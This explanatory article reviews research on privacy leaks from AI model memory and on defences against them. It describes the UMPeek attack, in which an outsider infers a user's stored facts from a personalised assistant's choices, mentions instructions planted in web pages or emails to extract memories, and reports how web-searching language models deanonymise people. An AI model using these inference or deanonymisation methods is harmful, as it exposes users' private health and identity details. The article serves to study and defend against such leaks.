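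Weeks later, the user asks the assistant to write a message to the letting desk about moving a payment date. The desk needs to know about the date, but a message that also explained the repayment schedule and named the centre would reveal the whole secret. A filter that checks each conversation as it comes in would have trouble preventing this, because the only conversation that mentions arrears isn't about the user.

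Yang and colleagues ran the cases through six memory systems that developers use to build assistants. Each system read the conversations in order, wrote its own memories and retrieved up to five of them for the later request. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, then answered the request, under instructions not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. The researchers ran every case three times and counted a disclosure if at least two of the answers connected the right person to the service, the place and the date.

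| What the model received | All the facts reached the model | Disclosed from retrieved memories | Disclosed when the model saw every stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| MemGPT | 100% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| SimpleMem | 81.5% | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| MemoryBank | 98.4% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| LangMem | 60.2% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| The original conversations in full | 100% | 22.9% | Not applicable |

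The memory systems disclosed less than the full conversations did, but partly because they lost information. LangMem, which had the lowest disclosure rate, often failed to save one of the facts. Memory systems can also make a secret easier to see. Of the 40 cases that A-Mem disclosed, 15 stayed hidden when the model read the original conversations.

To disclose private information, a model must have the facts in its prompt and connect them to one person. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the names and reference codes that recur across memories with a different label at each occurrence. In 207 cases where the service, place and date were still visible, A-Mem's disclosure rate fell from 16.4% to 7.7% and MemGPT's from 15.0% to 1.9%.

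With the memory systems, the model completed the requested task in only 13.5% to 20.1% of cases, so these results come from an assistant that often failed at its job. Six other open models had disclosure rates of 0.7% to 20.1% in various settings, and every memory system led to some disclosure with every model. The largest model had 31 billion parameters. Bigger commercial models would probably find the connections more easily, but they may also be better at leaving them out of a letter.

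### Guessing a memory from the assistant's choices

An assistant may reveal a private fact by acting on it, even if it never states the fact. An outsider can try to extract stored facts by planting instructions in a web page or email that the assistant reads, but Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that ordinary requests can be enough. In their attack, UMPeek, the outsider is someone the assistant deals with on the user's behalf, such as a colleague or a travel agent, who sees only the assistant's answers and never asks what it remembers.

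The attacker looks for choices that the request left open. Suppose Ana lets her assistant reply to a colleague who is arranging a staff trip.

| Colleague's request | Assistant's choice | What the colleague can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest somewhere for dinner | A restaurant that prints carbohydrate counts | Ana may count carbohydrates, or the restaurant may just be good |
| Suggest somewhere for dinner (again) | Another restaurant with carbohydrate counts | The choice was probably not a coincidence |
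| Choose sandwiches for the coach | Packs with nutrition labels | The guess also holds for a different task |
| Choose a hotel | One with a fridge in every room | Ana may need to keep something cold |

If the colleague had asked for a hotel with fridges, the answer would have revealed nothing, because the request itself would have explained it. UMPeek therefore ignores any choice that the request dictates. It picks each new request to distinguish between the remaining explanations, and drops a guess when a later choice contradicts it. It also infers no more than the evidence supports. In Li and colleagues' example, an assistant keeps choosing vegetarian food, and the attack infers only that the user has a vegetarian diet, without guessing whether the reason is health or ethics. Ana's colleague might well go further and guess that the fridge is for insulin.

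Li and colleagues tested UMPeek on almost 49,000 combinations of a user's request and a memory system, with up to 16 follow-up requests each. UMPeek's guesses had an F1 score of 0.619 out of 1, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven earlier attacks. Part of the gap arises because several of the earlier attacks try to extract stored text or hidden instructions, which were inaccessible in this test.

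UMPeek's success depends largely on how it chooses follow-up requests. On a smaller balanced set of cases, it scored 0.651, but only 0.281 when it had to work through a fixed list of about as many requests. The first answer alone scored 0.003, so an outsider who sends one request would usually learn very little.

The researchers also tested three commercial services that developers use to add memory to their assistants: Google's Vertex AI Memory Bank, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Memory and Mem0's hosted platform. They loaded invented chat histories, checked which facts each service had kept, and allowed each attack up to three requests. UMPeek scored 0.500 on average, and the best other method scored 0.180. In one case, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland returned a list chosen for photographers, which revealed the user's interest in travel photography.

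This commercial test used only 20 facts per service, all of which the service was known to have kept. On Google's service, the margins of error for UMPeek and the other attacks overlapped. The scores indicate how easily an outsider can infer a fact that a service has kept, but they don't measure how often the service keeps facts.

In the main tests, the memories were text or a graph linking people, things and dates. Li and colleagues argue that the form doesn't matter because the attack relies only on observed behaviour, but they did not test learned user embeddings. In Cho and Cheong's experiment, a model's answers reflected the personality behind a stored vector, which gives some reason to expect that UMPeek would also work on such embeddings, though perhaps less precisely.

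The attack also needs an assistant that answers other people, and Ana's colleague can't send requests to her ChatGPT account. The risk will grow if people start letting assistants handle their correspondence or negotiate with shops and airlines.

### Instructions to be discreet

The simplest defence is to tell the model to protect the user's privacy, but the effect varies widely between models. Under direct questioning in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test, the instruction cut Llama 4 Maverick's leaks from 18.72% to 0.46%, but Kimi K2's rose from 14.58% to 18.13%. On average, the assistants also became more useful, wrongly withholding a secret from someone entitled to know it in 28% of conversations, down from 36%. With or without the instruction, the search gave the model documents containing secrets in about 62% of the turns with people who shouldn't see them.

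Mireshghallah and colleagues found no such benefit. When they gave GPT-5 stricter instructions, it revealed fewer inappropriate facts but also fewer necessary ones. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary had a similar drawback. They got a better balance by having software repeatedly rewrite the instruction in response to the models' mistakes. The final version has the model sort memories into directly relevant, relevant to the setting and irrelevant.

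### Dividing memory by topic

Hannoon and colleagues sorted memories under headings such as health, employment and finance before the model read them, and tested this on PersistBench with seven models. When the sorting software could add headings, leakage fell by 8.8 percentage points on average, from 56.2% to about 47%. The models also used helpful memories slightly better, failing 20.7% of the time instead of 23.3%. With eleven fixed headings, leakage fell by 5.7 points, but the models used helpful memories slightly less well.

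This adds almost no overhead, but all the memories stay in the prompt, so the model still has to ignore the irrelevant ones. The headings helped least with memories that belong to several topics, such as insulin on a school trip. The test lists also had no more than 16 memories, whereas a long-standing user may have hundreds.

Taking memories out of the prompt prevents more leaks but also does more harm to personalisation. In the same tests, a similarity threshold of 0.5 cut leakage from 56.2% to 24.4%, but the models then usually failed to make full use of helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate language model choose the memories instead, leakage fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%, which seems a much better trade-off.

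### Checking the audience before retrieval

A provider can also choose memories by asking who will see the answer. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes attaching to every memory a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant may use a memory only if

V ⊆ A

where V is the set of people who can see the current conversation, A is the memory's list, and the symbol means that everyone in V is also in A. The software applies this rule before the model receives anything.

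Suppose Ana and her sister Clara share a chat with Ana's assistant, and Clara mentions her chemotherapy. The software lists Ana and Clara as the memory's audience, so the assistant can use it later with Ana alone or with both sisters. In a group chat that includes the head teacher, the software leaves the memory out because the head teacher isn't on the list. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public information. A false memory that someone plants in one chat also stays within that chat's audience.

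In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the prompt. The rule guarantees that result, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies it correctly. Liu did not measure how good the answers were, and the rule will sometimes block harmless facts. If Ana tells Clara and the head teacher in separate chats that she will be in Lisbon in August, the assistant can't mention it when all three are together, although they all know. Liu accepts this limitation because allowing the fact would mean guessing who knows what. If a summary mixes facts from several audiences, Liu's system withholds it from everyone except the owner. ChatGPT's memory summary also mixes facts in this way.

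The rule was written for shared conversations and doesn't directly cover the letter to the head teacher. When Ana asks for a draft, she is the only person in the chat, so the software would let the assistant use every memory about her. A provider could treat the head teacher as present, but then the assistant couldn't use anything Ana had told it in private, including the name of her class. She would have to type whatever she wanted the letter to say into each request.

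### Editing memories and filtering answers

Yang and colleagues compared five defences against secrets spread over several conversations. The table gives their results for A-Mem.

| Defence | Secrets disclosed | Tasks completed | Requests refused at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 7.2% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
| Mask or blur personal details in the memories | 0.0% | 5.2% | 26.9% |
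| Replace names and codes that link memories | 5.6% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| Retrieve one memory instead of up to five | 0.0% | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Filter the finished answer | 0.0% | 27.8% | 7.9% |

Masking details stopped the disclosures by removing most of what the assistant could use. Retrieving only one memory also stopped them, since no single memory held the whole secret, but the assistant completed about a third fewer tasks. After the links between memories were removed, the assistant completed nearly as many tasks as before, but it refused twice as many requests and gave less helpful answers to tasks that relied on remembered content.

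Filtering did best. A separate model reads the draft and removes details that the task doesn't call for, or blocks the answer. The rise in completed tasks overstates the benefit, because some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details, which the filter removes. Tasks that needed remembered content showed no similar gain. The filter was also told what each task allowed the assistant to share. In everyday use, software would have to work that out from a request such as "write to the head teacher about the coach".

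A filter that checks one answer at a time is much weaker against UMPeek, because a restaurant recommendation contains no private fact to remove. Li and colleagues tested one defence that checks whether each answer suits the setting and another that assesses how the person asking might use it. After 16 follow-up requests, the attack still recovered about 65% as much as it did with no defence when facing the first, and about 90% when facing the second.

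Their own defence compares the assistant's actual choice with the one it would have made without any memories. It adds up the differences over successive requests and withholds further personalised choices once the total passes a limit. UMPeek's average score fell to 0.187, compared with about 0.32 and 0.44 for the defences that check single answers. The effect on the assistant's usefulness varied by task. It scored 0.48 on a multiple-choice test of personalised advice, against 0.66 and 0.68 with the other two defences, and 0.36 on tasks that required it to use tools, against 0.12 and 0.39. No limit they tested prevented recovery while keeping the assistant as useful as it was without a defence.

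## Anonymising a profile and adding noise to it

Filtering an assistant's answers leaves the stored profile unchanged, so anyone who copies it can still read everything in it. The provider or the user's own software can instead alter the profile before storing it or passing it on. The simplest methods blank out names, and the most formal ones replace facts at random under a mathematical privacy guarantee.

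### Removing names and numbers

Researchers who publish collections of chats commonly use software such as Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft. It looks for names, places, dates, phone numbers and similar items, and masks each one with a label. Suppose Ana's profile contains this sentence:

"Ana teaches ten-year-olds in Lyon, takes insulin and took her class to Annecy in May."

Masking would turn it into something like this:

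"PERSON teaches ten-year-olds in PLACE, takes insulin and took her class to PLACE in DATE."

Removing names, places and numbers takes almost no computation and keeps most of the meaning. A thief could no longer search the database for Ana's name. But "insulin" stays because it isn't a name, a place or a number, and so does everything else Ana said in ordinary words.

Ordinary comments can reveal personal traits. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled traits such as age, location, income and occupation by hand. Using only the comments, OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the labels with its first guess 85% of the time. In one example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The users never confirmed the labels, so the 85% measures agreement with careful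 human readers.

The researchers then used a commercial Microsoft tool to mask places, people, organisations, dates, ages and numbers in the comments. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from 86% to 55%. Masking worked best where people had stated a trait outright, cutting accuracy across the traits tested by 41 percentage points. It cut accuracy by 8 points on the comments that human readers had found hardest, though there were few of these comments.

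### Finding the person

A language model with web search can combine details that many people share, such as living in Melbourne, and look for a person who matches. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. It correctly identified 226 people (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide their identity, so the share identified would probably be lower among users who are.

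Interviews are closer to what people tell an assistant. Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals about their work, with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had described past research in these interviews, and judged that the model identified nine correctly and two wrongly. A description of a research project can lead to a published paper, whereas most jobs leave less of a public record. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) checked all 1,250 interviews and verified matches for 43 (3.4%).

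Ana's risk is probably nearer to 3.4% than to 67% if the attacker is a stranger. But her school's website might describe a class trip to Annecy and name the teacher who led it. That possibility is also relevant to whether a masked profile counts as anonymous under EU law.

To measure how much masking helps, Wen and Li needed to know who each interview was about, so they used 822 interviews that a language model wrote from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The strongest attackers identified 47% to 48% of the subjects. Three openly available models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training, so taking a page offline would not fully protect the person it describes.

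Wen and Li then altered 143 interviews whose subjects at least one of twelve attackers had already identified. The table shows the share of subjects that the attackers still identified.

| Change to the interview | Average of twelve attackers | Kimi K3, an open model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names and similar items masked | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% | 65.0% |
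| Phrases that had helped earlier attackers removed | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters. Attackers usually identified people from a combination of ordinary phrases, such as a role, a project and a length of time. Wen and Li also report that at least one attacker identified 85.3% of people after masking. Kimi K3 alone scored 85.3%, so either the other attackers found no one that Kimi K3 missed or the combined share is higher. These percentages describe people whom an attacker could already find, and they would be much lower for a random group of professionals.

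Adding false details worked about as well as removing the revealing phrases, but several models detected the contradictions and disregarded them as transcription errors. An attacker misled by a false detail may also name an innocent person. A profile full of false details would be of little use to a personalised assistant.

Wen and Li also instructed the models not to identify anyone, which cut average accuracy to 21.6%. A real attacker would leave that instruction out. When the models withheld the name, their searches had already found it in 37% of cases.

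### Rewriting with a language model

If language models are good at spotting revealing phrases, they can also help to remove them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, set two models to work in turn. One tries to infer traits from the text and explains its reasoning. The other rewrites the passages that gave the traits away:

new text = rewriter(current text, guesses about the current text)

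The cycle repeats until the first model can infer nothing more or a fixed number of rounds is complete. If Ana had written that she spent Sunday marking thirty exercise books, the first model would infer that she is a teacher and give the exercise books as evidence. The second might rewrite the sentence to say that she spent Sunday catching up on work.

GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the traits from the original comments of 426 of the Reddit profiles, 66.3% after commercial masking, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4. With repeated rewriting that left out the explanations, about ten percentage points more of the traits could still be inferred. In a study with 50 participants, rewritten texts scored 0.89 out of 1 for readability and masked ones 0.38.

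Broad traits were harder to hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%. Some guesses relied on stereotypes, such as inferring someone's sex from a discussion of lipstick, and no rewriter can prevent those without changing what the text is about.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested rewriting against attackers that search the web, using 53 of the Anthropic interviews whose subjects an earlier attack had identified. The paper's own method, AURA, first uses a model with web search to find details that could identify the particular person, including details outside a standard list such as age and occupation. It masks the passages that reveal those details, writes several replacements for each, and keeps the version that reveals least. The paper measured usefulness as the share of 4,758 pairs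 that a judge model could still recover. Each pair linked a fact about the interviewee to something they had said.

| Method | Subjects identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions on what to keep | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, with a brief instruction | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' repeated rewriting | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
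| AURA with the search for extra details | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |

The ranges cover three attacking models and, for AURA, three versions. A single rewrite that preserves as much as possible gave little more protection than masking. AURA did better than repeated rewriting on both measures, but the sample was only 53 interviews, so the true identification rate could be as high as about 6% even where an attacker identified nobody. Li, Wen and Li also caution that AURA offers no formal guarantee and that a stronger attacker may find clues that these three missed.

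Rewriting suits text for publication better than an assistant's memory. A rewriter could turn "User takes insulin" into "User travels with something that must stay cool", and the assistant would still put an insulated pouch on the Lisbon packing list. But the rewritten memory would not help if Ana asked about carbohydrates in a canteen menu, because the assistant would need the private detail that she takes insulin.

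### Rewording a request before sending it

A user can also keep a fact out of memory by not mentioning herself in the question. Attribution Shield, the prototype by Dash and colleagues, is meant to help with this. It uses a model that imitates ChatGPT's memory to predict what ChatGPT might save from a message, then suggests a version that asks for the same help without linking the subject to the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" Ana's question might become "What should a teacher pack for a three-day class trip, and how do people keep insulin cool?"

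Dash and colleagues report that over 94% of the reworded requests prevented attribution to the user, but their test measured only whether rewording reduced attribution, not whether any remained. For about 36 requests, GPT-4o chose whether the original or the new wording attributed less to the user. It chose the new wording 94.4% of the time when a model trained on the task did the rewording, and every time when the model had only seen examples in its prompt. With so few requests, the 94.4% could reflect a true share of about 80%. The researchers don't report checking whether ChatGPT would still have saved a memory.

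Two of the researchers judged that the reworded requests got answers as useful as the original requests did in 87% to 91% of cases. They rated only the immediate answers. Ana would get advice about insulin in May, but her August list would leave out the pouch unless she asked again.

Rewording also leaves a message's topic visible to the provider, which could still infer from repeated questions about insulin that a user has diabetes. The tool has to read the original message, and the prototype's models, with 20 to 32 billion parameters, ran on the researchers' servers. These models are too large for an ordinary phone, so most users would have to trust another company with the text they wanted to hide.

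### Differential privacy

Staab and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model, or a reader with background knowledge, may infer personal details from an anonymised text even if GPT-4 cannot. Differential privacy makes the output partly random, so its protection does not depend on the attacker's ability or knowledge. Developers can apply it to stored embeddings, to the training of a model shared by many phones, or to the facts in a single profile.

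Suppose a survey asks Ana whether she takes insulin. She gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who takes insulin as from someone who doesn't. An insurer that had estimated a 5% chance that she takes it would raise its estimate to about 14% after seeing her "yes". No software could make the insurer certain from that answer alone.

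Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, give the general definition for data that people randomise themselves before sending it. A random procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

The number ε is the privacy budget. In the survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. At ε = 0 the output reveals nothing about the input, and larger values allow it to reveal more. The definition implies that later processing of the output can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. It also implies that if Ana answers several questions about the same fact, their budgets add up.

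Applying this to ordinary text is difficult. Batan Arachchige and colleagues randomise a message letter by letter. Each character survives with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 93)

and otherwise becomes one of 93 other printable characters. At ε = 5, about 61% of characters survive, or roughly four of the seven letters in "insulin". The assistant's model then repairs the text as if correcting typing errors. It restores common words easily from the context, but not rare ones. In the paper's example, the surname Harlan comes back as Halld. In their tests, the model recovered names and other identifiers little more often than it would recover random strings.

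Adding noise to each character works for a surname, but "insulin" is a common word, and a model that reads "I'll need to keep my iKsul#n cool" will almost certainly repair it. The method therefore protects the same kind of detail as masking, without anyone having to find the details first. The characters' privacy budgets also add up, so at 5 per character the seven letters of "insulin" use 35.

Li, Wen and Li tested a method that randomises whole words. With a privacy budget of 10 per word or piece of a word, no attacker identified any of the 53 interviewees, but the judge could not recover any of the useful information. With a budget of 140, the judge recovered 59.3% of it and the attackers identified between 4 and 10 people. AURA did better on both measures, but it offers no privacy guarantee.

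### Shared and withheld facts

These methods randomise facts that Ana is happy to share along with those she isn't. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the user mark each profile entry as shared or withheld, and adds noise only to the withheld entries. Ana might share her language and her liking for trains, but withhold her occupation, age and education. Software she trusts then prepares a version of the profile for each release, before the language model receives anything.

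The definition treats the shared facts as public. It also treats as public the request itself, the names of the fields and the user's choice for each one. Call all of this c. If u and u′ are two profiles with the same c but any withheld values at all, the release procedure M must satisfy, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(u; c) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(u′; c) ∈ S]

Someone who sees the released profile, and already knows everything Ana shared, can therefore learn only a limited amount more about what she withheld.

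For each withheld field, the software has a fixed public list of broad categories. The list for occupation comes mainly from the International Labour Organization's ten major groups. The software gives each category y a score s(y) between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the true value, based on the similarity of their embeddings. It then draws one category at random:

Pr(y) ∝ exp(ε · s(y) / 2)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the software computes the right-hand side for every category and divides each result by the total. Suppose there were only three groups, with these invented scores for Ana's job:

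| Group | Score | Weight at ε = 2 | Probability at ε = 2 | Weight at ε = 16 | Probability at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 0.9 | e^0.9 = 2.46 | 40% | e^7.2 = 1,339 | 80% |
| Technicians and associate professionals | 0.7 | e^0.7 = 2.01 | 33% | e^5.6 = 270 | 16% |
| Clerical support workers | 0.5 | e^0.5 = 1.65 | 27% | e^4.0 = 55 | 3% |

The released group is more likely to be wrong than right at ε = 2, and usually right at ε = 16. But this increase in ε raises the guaranteed factor e^ε from about 7 to about 9 million, which is so large that the guarantee gives almost no privacy protection.

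The formula divides by 2 because changing Ana's occupation can affect both each weight and the total that divides it. It changes any score by at most 1, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The total can change by up to the same factor in the opposite direction, so the ratio of weight to total changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

The actual leak is usually much smaller than this worst case. Suppose Clara's job has the same scores as Ana's in reverse order. At ε = 16, Ana's profile would be about 25 times as likely as Clara's to produce "Professionals" (80.5% against 3.3%). That is evidence about which of them it describes, but far weaker than a factor of 9 million would be. For budgets this large, measuring what the releases disclose makes more sense than relying on the formula.

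The budget covers the whole profile and is split equally among the withheld fields. If Ana withheld four fields with a total budget of 16, each would get 4. Her occupation would then be released as "Professionals" 47% of the time instead of 80%. The more fields she withholds, the less the assistant learns from each released category.

### Shared facts that betray withheld ones

The researchers describe a user who shares the occupation "cultural project manager" but withholds a work history of internships in European cultural projects. Adding noise to the work history does little to protect it if the user still shares the occupation. Ana would have the same problem if she withheld her occupation but shared that she has every July off work and needs thirty worksheets by Monday.

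Li, Peng and colleagues built two versions of the method. DP-SLOT randomises each withheld field separately and copies the shared fields unchanged. DP-BLOCK first looks for shared fields that could reveal a withheld one and treats them as withheld too, a step called policy closure. In their example, the released occupation becomes "Managers".

DP-BLOCK also draws related fields together, so that it seldom describes someone under 18 with a doctorate. For two fields, the rule becomes

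Pr(y₁, y₂) ∝ exp( 2 · J(y₁, y₂) + ½ · (ε₁s₁(y₁) + ε₂s₂(y₂)) )

where J, between 0 and 1, is a small model's estimate of how plausible the combination is. J depends only on the public categories, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

Closure is the weaker part. To keep the proof valid, the model that makes the decision can't be given the withheld values, so it judges the fields mainly by their names. It would probably link "occupation" to "work history", but not a field called "travel preferences" in which Ana had mentioned a fridge for her medicine. On the questions used to choose its settings, its decisions had an F1 score of only 0.41 out of 1. Even so, in a test on 100 profiles, turning closure off raised the share of withheld facts disclosed from 15.3% to 20.4% when the profile was a list, and from 20.2% to 25.8% when it was running text.

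### What Profile-DP achieved

The main test used 500 real requests to assistants, each paired with a profile of the person making the request and invented choices about what to share. The researchers tried 13 total budgets, doubling from 2 to 8,192. They used a judge model and a text search to count how many withheld facts the released profile revealed, either word for word or paraphrased.

At every budget, DP-BLOCK kept 89% of the shared facts and disclosed at most 35% of the withheld ones. Rival methods that rewrite the whole profile kept at most 18% of the shared facts whenever they disclosed no more than DP-BLOCK at the same budget. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the researchers counted a shared fact as kept only if its exact words survived. If a method changed "cultural project manager" to "manager of cultural projects", they would have counted that fact as lost.

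DP-BLOCK's disclosure stays limited even at a budget of 8,192 because the software can only ever release a broad category. DP-Fusion, an earlier method that also distinguishes shared from withheld text, did better on running text at budgets up to 256, but its disclosure climbed to 73% above that.

The table gives results for profiles in list form at a budget of 64. The last column runs from −1 to 1, and a positive number means the judge model preferred answers written with the full original profile.

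| Profile that the model received | Withheld facts disclosed | Shared facts kept | Preference for answers from the full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full original | 96.0% | 98.2% | 0 |
| DP-SLOT | 22.1% | 98.2% | 0.020 |
| DP-BLOCK | 14.9% | 89.0% | 0.036 |
| Withheld facts deleted, shared ones masked with Presidio | 6.6% | 74.0% | −0.031 |
| No profile | 0% | 0% | −0.268 |

The judge preferred answers written with no profile to those written with the full one. It was rating general quality, so the test can't show which answers suited the person better. The researchers say correct use of personal facts needs to be assessed separately.

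This leaves open whether adding noise is better than deleting the withheld facts and leaving the shared ones untouched. The table has no row for exactly that approach. Profile-DP's advantage over deletion is that it gives the model a rough version of a withheld fact, but that version is often wrong. In an example at a budget of 64, the internships in cultural projects became "Clerical support workers" under DP-BLOCK and "Plant and machine operators" under DP-SLOT. An assistant that used either label would give worse advice than one with no information about the person's work.

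### Outside the guarantee

The guarantee doesn't cover anything a reader can work out from the shared facts or the request. If Ana withholds her health details and then types "I'll need to keep my insulin cool", her message counts as public under the definition. In the main test, a separate model reduced each request to the bare task before Profile-DP began.

The software adds no noise to health details because the public lists cover only gender, age, location, nationality, languages, marital status, children, personal connections, occupation, work history and education. It deletes any other withheld value, so "User takes insulin" would disappear. This protects Ana's privacy, but she could get the same result by removing the entry herself. Some lists are so short that a category reveals the whole fact. "Divorced" is one of six entries for marital status, and if the software draws the correct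 entry, it reveals the person's exact status.

Drawing a new random value each time weakens the protection. If the software drew a new occupation for Ana in each of ten conversations, at ε = 2 each time, the combined budget would be 20 and the guaranteed factor about 485 million. Anyone who saw all ten could guess Ana's real group from the one that came up most often. Drawing once and reusing the result avoids this. DP-SLOT allows it, but DP-BLOCK can treat different fields as withheld for different requests, so its releases can't automatically be reused.

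Profile-DP also assumes that the original profile stays somewhere the user trusts. ChatGPT and Gemini store memories about users on the provider's servers. If OpenAI or Google ran Profile-DP there, it could limit the information about Ana that reaches another company's model or a connected service, but the provider would still hold the sentence about her insulin.

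## Personalising on the device, alone or with a server's help

Profile-DP needs a trusted place to keep the original profile, and Ana's own phone is the obvious choice. If the assistant's model runs there too, information about her insulin never has to reach a provider. But a phone can only run a small model. High-end phones have 12 to 16 GB of working memory for everything they do, and the weights of one typical on-device model take up 3.2 GB even when compressed, according to Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*. Small models store less knowledge and write worse than those in data centres, so adapting to one person helps them more.

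### Three ways to adapt a small model

The simplest method is to put stored notes in the prompt. The phone searches Ana's notes and adds the relevant ones to her question. This needs no training, but the model has to process the notes every time, which slows its answers.

Notes also take up space in the model's input. *Clustering-Driven Memory Compression for On-Device Large Language Models* (Bohdal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studies phone-sized models that can take in only 1,024 to 2,048 tokens at once. The method compresses each past text into 128 vectors that the model reads like words, so eight texts take up the space of 1,024 tokens. Sorting the texts into four groups of similar ones and averaging the vectors within each group halves that space. Averaged over three models, this scored slightly better than keeping all 1,024 vectors for writing headlines and rewording tweets, and clearly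 better for tagging films. Averaging all eight texts together saved more space but scored lower on all three tasks, probably because it blended unrelated information.

The phone could instead train an adapter on Ana's writing. Training takes far more memory than answering, because the computer has to keep every layer's intermediate results to work out how to change each weight. In *LOCAL* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a model with about 7 billion parameters learned from its user during ordinary use. Its weights took up 13.5 GB, and total memory use peaked at between 21.6 and 23.5 GB on a graphics card with 24 GB. A phone would use a smaller model, but it also has much less memory, and Augenstein and colleagues consider this kind of training infeasible on phones for current models.

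One proposal is to generate the adapter instead, using a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. Suppose Ana's phone feeds it eight of her school reports. The phone's own language model, with a small helper adapter attached, turns the reports into one user embedding. A set of small networks then converts that embedding into the weights of Ana's adapter. These steps use forward passes, the same kind of calculation as answering a question. Most of the computation goes into training the hypernetwork on many other people's writing, which a developer does once in a data centre.

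The table compares the three methods using Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures the word overlap between the generated text and what the person wrote, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Notes in the prompt | Trained adapter | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to set up for one user | Almost none | Highest | Low |
| Delay for each question | Longest | Shortest | Shortest |
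| Personal data to store | The notes | 0.63 million weights | 0.63 million weights |
| Extra weights needed during set-up | None | None | 14.1 million, which the phone can then delete |
| Score on product reviews | 32.57 | 33.27 | 34.08 |
| Score on Reddit posts | 23.06 | 26.84 | 27.70 |
| Users who did better than with one shared adapter (reviews) | 37% | 60% | 77% |
| Users who did better than with one shared adapter (Reddit) | 3% | 60% | 79% |

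At two bytes per weight, the finished adapter would take up about 1.3 MB, less than a typical photo.

Personalisation accounts for little of the gain. With no adapter, the model scored 23.12 on product reviews. A single adapter trained on everyone's reviews raised this to 33.06, and a generated personal adapter added one more point. That point seems to come from personalisation, because the score fell to 31.93 when the researchers generated each person's adapter from someone else's examples.

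The comparison put the trained adapters at a disadvantage, because they had only eight examples per user and two training steps. Augenstein and colleagues regard so little data as normal on a phone, but Ana has two years of school reports. The researchers reported no timings from an actual phone. They expect generated adapters to work poorly for unusual users, because the hypernetwork relies on each user's similarity to the people in its training data.

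None of the test tasks depended on a fact like Ana's insulin. The researchers recommend generated adapters for lasting traits, such as writing style, and retrieved notes for the facts a particular request needs. A phone assistant would probably use both.

### Choosing what the phone remembers

A phone that stored every page and chat it came across would run short of space. *From Volume to Value* (Lee, Kim and Gong, 2026) describes EPIC, software that uses a list of the owner's preferences to decide what to keep. EPIC computes an embedding of each new item and drops the item unless its cosine similarity to at least one preference is 0.3 or more. A language model then labels each remaining item "keep" or "discard" and writes a short instruction about when to use each item it keeps. Later searches look through these instructions.

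If Ana's list includes "needs to keep medicine cool when travelling", an article about Lisbon hotels with fridges might pass both checks and be saved to memory with the instruction "Use when suggesting accommodation".

In a test with chat histories, EPIC stored 0.37 MB, compared with 59.31 MB for an ordinary index of everything. The share of answers that respected the user's preferences rose from 27.9% to 65.6%. The accuracy tests ran on a server. On a Samsung Galaxy Z Flip 6, searching the memory took about 5 milliseconds and adding an item took about 250 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the language model's check.

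EPIC also adjusts each search. It finds the preference p closest to the question q, adds the two embeddings and rescales the result to length 1:

new query = (q + p) / |q + p|

Suppose, with invented two-number embeddings, that the question q is (1, 0), the preference p is (0.6, 0.8) and the stored instruction about fridges is (0.28, 0.96). Adding the preference changes the query to (0.89, 0.45) and raises its similarity to the instruction from 0.28 to 0.68. This could help retrieve a note about insulin for a question about packing. But EPIC adds only the closest preference, and if Ana's list also includes "travels with hand luggage only", EPIC would probably add that one instead.

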